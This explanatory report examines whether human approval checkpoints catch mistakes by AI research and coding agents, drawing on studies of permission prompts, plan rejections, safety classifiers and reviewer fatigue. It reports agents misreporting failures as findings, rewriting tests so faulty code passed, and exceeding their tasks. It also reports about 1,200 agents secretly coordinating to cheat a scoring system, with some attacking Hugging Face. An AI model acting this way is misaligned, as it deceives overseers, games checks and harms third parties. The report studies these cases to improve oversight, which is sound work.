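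The agents made very similar choices. Four of the five studies used the same new kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. During development, the wording of the area strongly affected which candidates the agent proposed. In one computer science run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage and similar topics, which resembled the limits on the agent's own computer. After the instructions were changed to suggest societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates addressed them. Other parts of the instructions changed too, but this suggests that one sentence from a person at the start can shape the research more than a choice among the resulting candidates.

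### How well agents judge research

Tests by the research group Epoch AI give reason for caution about the agents' own judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models that attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular concern when an agent scores its own candidate questions.

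*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on generated text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The leading models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much older model.

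Agents also struggle to find new ways to reach a goal they have been given. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

These results support having somebody else check an agent's choice of question, but they don't show that the user would choose better. The test suggested earlier for HLER's question gate could help settle this if reviewers compared the finished studies without knowing who had chosen each question.

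### A good question and the intended question

None of these studies tested whether people can recognise their own question. The expert reviewers and grant panels judged proposals that others had written for other purposes. In the five autonomous runs, no user wanted a particular answer, so there was no user intention for the agents to misread.

When the manager says that "productivity" means output per unit of labour cost, they are stating what they want to know, not making a forecast. A labour economist might well be right to warn that the question is hard to answer or has already been studied, but could not overrule the manager on what the request meant. The manager has no such authority on whether the question is a good one, and agents that have inspected the data may know more about that than the manager does.

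The manager can still make mistakes about the intended question. They may read the proposed wording carelessly, or may not have decided what they want, like the researchers using Cocoa who changed their plans after seeing early results. They may also be wrong about which facts would help the company's board. Other people can argue with them about that, but an agent should not quietly substitute another question.

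If the only prompt at a checkpoint is "Do you approve this question?", the manager has to give both judgements in one answer. The prompt could instead be "Would an answer to this help you decide whether to continue home working?", with the agents' concerns listed separately, such as missing data or earlier studies with the same aim. If there are too few data on companies for a reliable answer, the agents should say so and offer the study of individual workers as an alternative. Only the manager can say whether a less reliable answer about companies would be more useful to them than a reliable one about workers.

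A user who asks for "an interesting paper on labour economics", however, has hardly any particular question in mind, so approving one is almost entirely a prediction of how well the research will turn out. The money for a checkpoint may be better spent on running several of the candidate questions.

If a goal is wrong because the agents misunderstood the request, grant scores are a poor guide to the chance of catching it, which is d in the earlier formula.

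## What use in practice and interviews show

Most of the available data on approval in daily work comes from coding tools, where a user may answer dozens of requests a day. A research goal comes up for approval perhaps once or twice in a project, so this data is only indirect evidence of how people approve goals. Data on plan approvals is stronger evidence than data on approvals of single commands.

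### Prompts that users approve and plans that they reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a research goal, a plan comes up less often than a command, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. The rejection rate for plans is therefore an encouraging sign for goal approval.

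It doesn't show that users catch the errors in plans. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, while a first draft of a plan may often need changes. A user may also reject a sound plan because they have just thought of something to add. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted about 87% of plans, good or bad, but the researchers had set the tasks, and people may be more critical of plans for their own work.

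The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that people read less carefully, but the agent may also have improved.

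To measure what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling the testers which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier that checks actions in place of a person blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea behind Turan's model, that reviewers have a limited supply of attention. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

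The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier. Participants in Yan's permission experiment did much better, refusing 60% of overreaching actions, but 7 of the 18 actions in that experiment were overreaching. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

If the manager caught wrong research goals only 13.6% of the time, the single-worker checkpoint in the earlier worked example would be a net loss. The manager could well do better, since spotting a misread goal takes less technical knowledge, but no developer appears to have run the same test with a misread goal.

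Anthropic began making the classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. With software handling permission prompts, people could pay more attention to goals, which the classifier doesn't check.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on how clearly the user states what they want. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user intended, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could similarly treat approval of a vague research goal as blanket consent.

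In a multi-agent system, a subagent gets its instructions from the orchestrator, and a classifier that monitors only the subagent would misclassify them as the user's. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the orchestrator delegates the work. A research system could check goals in the same way, by comparing each worker's assignment with the approved question before the worker starts.

### From approving to interrupting

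As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve less by hand and interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

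That is plausible, but an agent that never stops for approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate doesn't measure how often users failed to step in when they should have.

Users rarely interrupt Claude to change the goal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% changed the requirements. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval in 11%.

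People who use agents for coding may seldom need to interrupt them to change the goal, because a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds and they can write a new message when it ends. A manager whose agents work overnight can't rely on such short turns to redirect them.

People also make most of the decisions about goals even when no checkpoint requires it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions were also more likely to succeed when the user seemed to know the subject. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. This suggests that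 a checkpoint's value depends partly on how well the reviewer knows the subject.

Academic scientists show a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses how 1,819 of them used ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the AI to propose something to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

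A scientist who brings their own question has less need to approve one that agents wrote from scratch. But refining a question can change it, so a checkpoint should show the original and refined versions together.

### Reports of agents damaging files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had destroyed or leaked files, or had a flaw that might let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

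In most of the 105 cases, then, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had persuaded the user to keep prompts switched on. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people seldom publicly report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

In 76 of the 290 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it understood the task but went beyond it. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Others, asked to repair a program, changed the tests so that the faulty program passed. If a user had approved the goal "make the tests pass", these agents would have met it. Approving a success criterion therefore helps only if agents can't meet it in a way that defeats its purpose.

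Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. The system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer requests to the user.

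Being able to undo file changes lets the user judge what a command did rather than predict what it will do. In the remote-work project, it would protect the payroll table from accidental deletion. It would help much less with a misread goal, because undoing the changes would not recover the time spent on the wrong study.

### Permissions that agents respect while exceeding the task

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be over-represented.

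| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| They are less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |

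47.7% of practitioners say they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command. Practitioners may take more care with their own code, or they may overestimate how carefully they read. One interviewee described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

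Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference, and that software shouldn't treat it as a reason to stop asking. This objection applies directly to features like SmartPause in AutoResearchClaw, which asks less often at stages where the user has rarely objected.

Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another had granted full permission and found extra files and a changed project description. Similarly, agents with permission to read staff records for the remote-work study might rank individual employees. The manager can object to this by pointing to the approved goal, but somebody has to compare the work with that goal while the agents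 are running.

This finding rests on a few people's recollections. After a trial, Salerno and colleagues dropped their survey question about unexpected behaviour because the answer options seemed too restrictive, so they can't estimate how common such behaviour is.

Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. If the manager refuses access to the payroll table, they may object only to the use of that table or to any study of individual pay. If they can only click "deny", the agents might try to work out people's pay from other records.

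### Aims that nobody approved

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Each had an assigned task, but many joined shared projects to trick the test's scoring system, and some took assignments from other agents. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though their reasoning showed they recognised this was outside their tasks.

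Nobody had approved these aims, and the assigned tasks had not changed. Approving a goal at the start therefore doesn't control what agents pursue later. Checking only whether the official research question has changed could miss new aims like these, so somebody also has to examine what the agents are doing and asking each other to do.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which is one reason they looked for ways to cheat. A research question that the data can't answer might create similar pressure to cheat. Checking the data before approving the question, as HLER does, could remove some of that pressure.

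### What scientists want to check and decide

Interviews with scientists address research goals more directly, though they record opinions rather than behaviour. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Ai2, which develops open AI models and research tools, found them through a network it had built during earlier surveys. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that all 17 were US researchers and that they did not share a single boundary for acceptable use.

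Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust in the interviews:

- validation, or whether researchers can verify the work
- privacy, or whether sensitive information stays protected
- objectivity, or whether researchers can recognise bias
- accountability, or who has to check the findings and stand behind them
- transparency, or whether researchers can see how the agent reached its answer.

A study of national output could do well on all five and still be the wrong study for the manager. The list is mostly about how agents conduct research, so it is more useful for plan approval and later checks than for goal approval.

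Many participants were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how to evaluate them. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. They can learn most of this only after the work begins, so a single approval at the start would not be enough.

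Some researchers wanted to keep doing certain work themselves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the result. An early-career biologist was limiting their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing. A checkpoint where they can only approve or reject the work does little for either of them.

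Scientists in another study, *From Overload to Insights* (2026), were willing to rely on an agent if it gave references, showed how it was working and let them intervene. A plan also made its work easier for them to review. These findings explain why scientists accept an agent, but acceptance is not the same as calibrated trust, since a wrong plan can also come with citations and an explanation.

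### Keeping reviewers able to judge

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight, as developers now design it, weakens the abilities it depends on. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own job, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read. As the agent takes over more of the work, users get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make matters worse if developers use them to train later models.

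The evidence cited for a loss of skill comes largely from chatbots, coding and older kinds of automation. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research found that users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Some of the evidence is preliminary, including a study linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker brain connectivity. These studies make a loss of skill plausible, but they don't show how quickly a scientist who approves research plans would lose the ability to judge them.

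The figures for Claude Code support the argument only in part. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but users reject many plans, and experienced users interrupt more than new ones. People may stay more engaged with decisions about the direction of the work than with a long series of commands.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them regain an overview after the agent has worked alone. They want organisations to train reviewers to notice fatigue, rotate them and preserve their professional skills. These measures take time, and not all of them suit every kind of approval. Rotation could work for permission prompts, which any trained colleague can answer. It would work badly for approving goals, because a colleague who takes over from the manager may not know which kind of productivity the manager meant.

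A brief delay could be more useful for goals. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. The software could therefore ask the manager to write one sentence about what they want to find out before showing the agents' proposed question. If the manager writes about companies and the proposal is about industries, the mismatch will be much harder to overlook.
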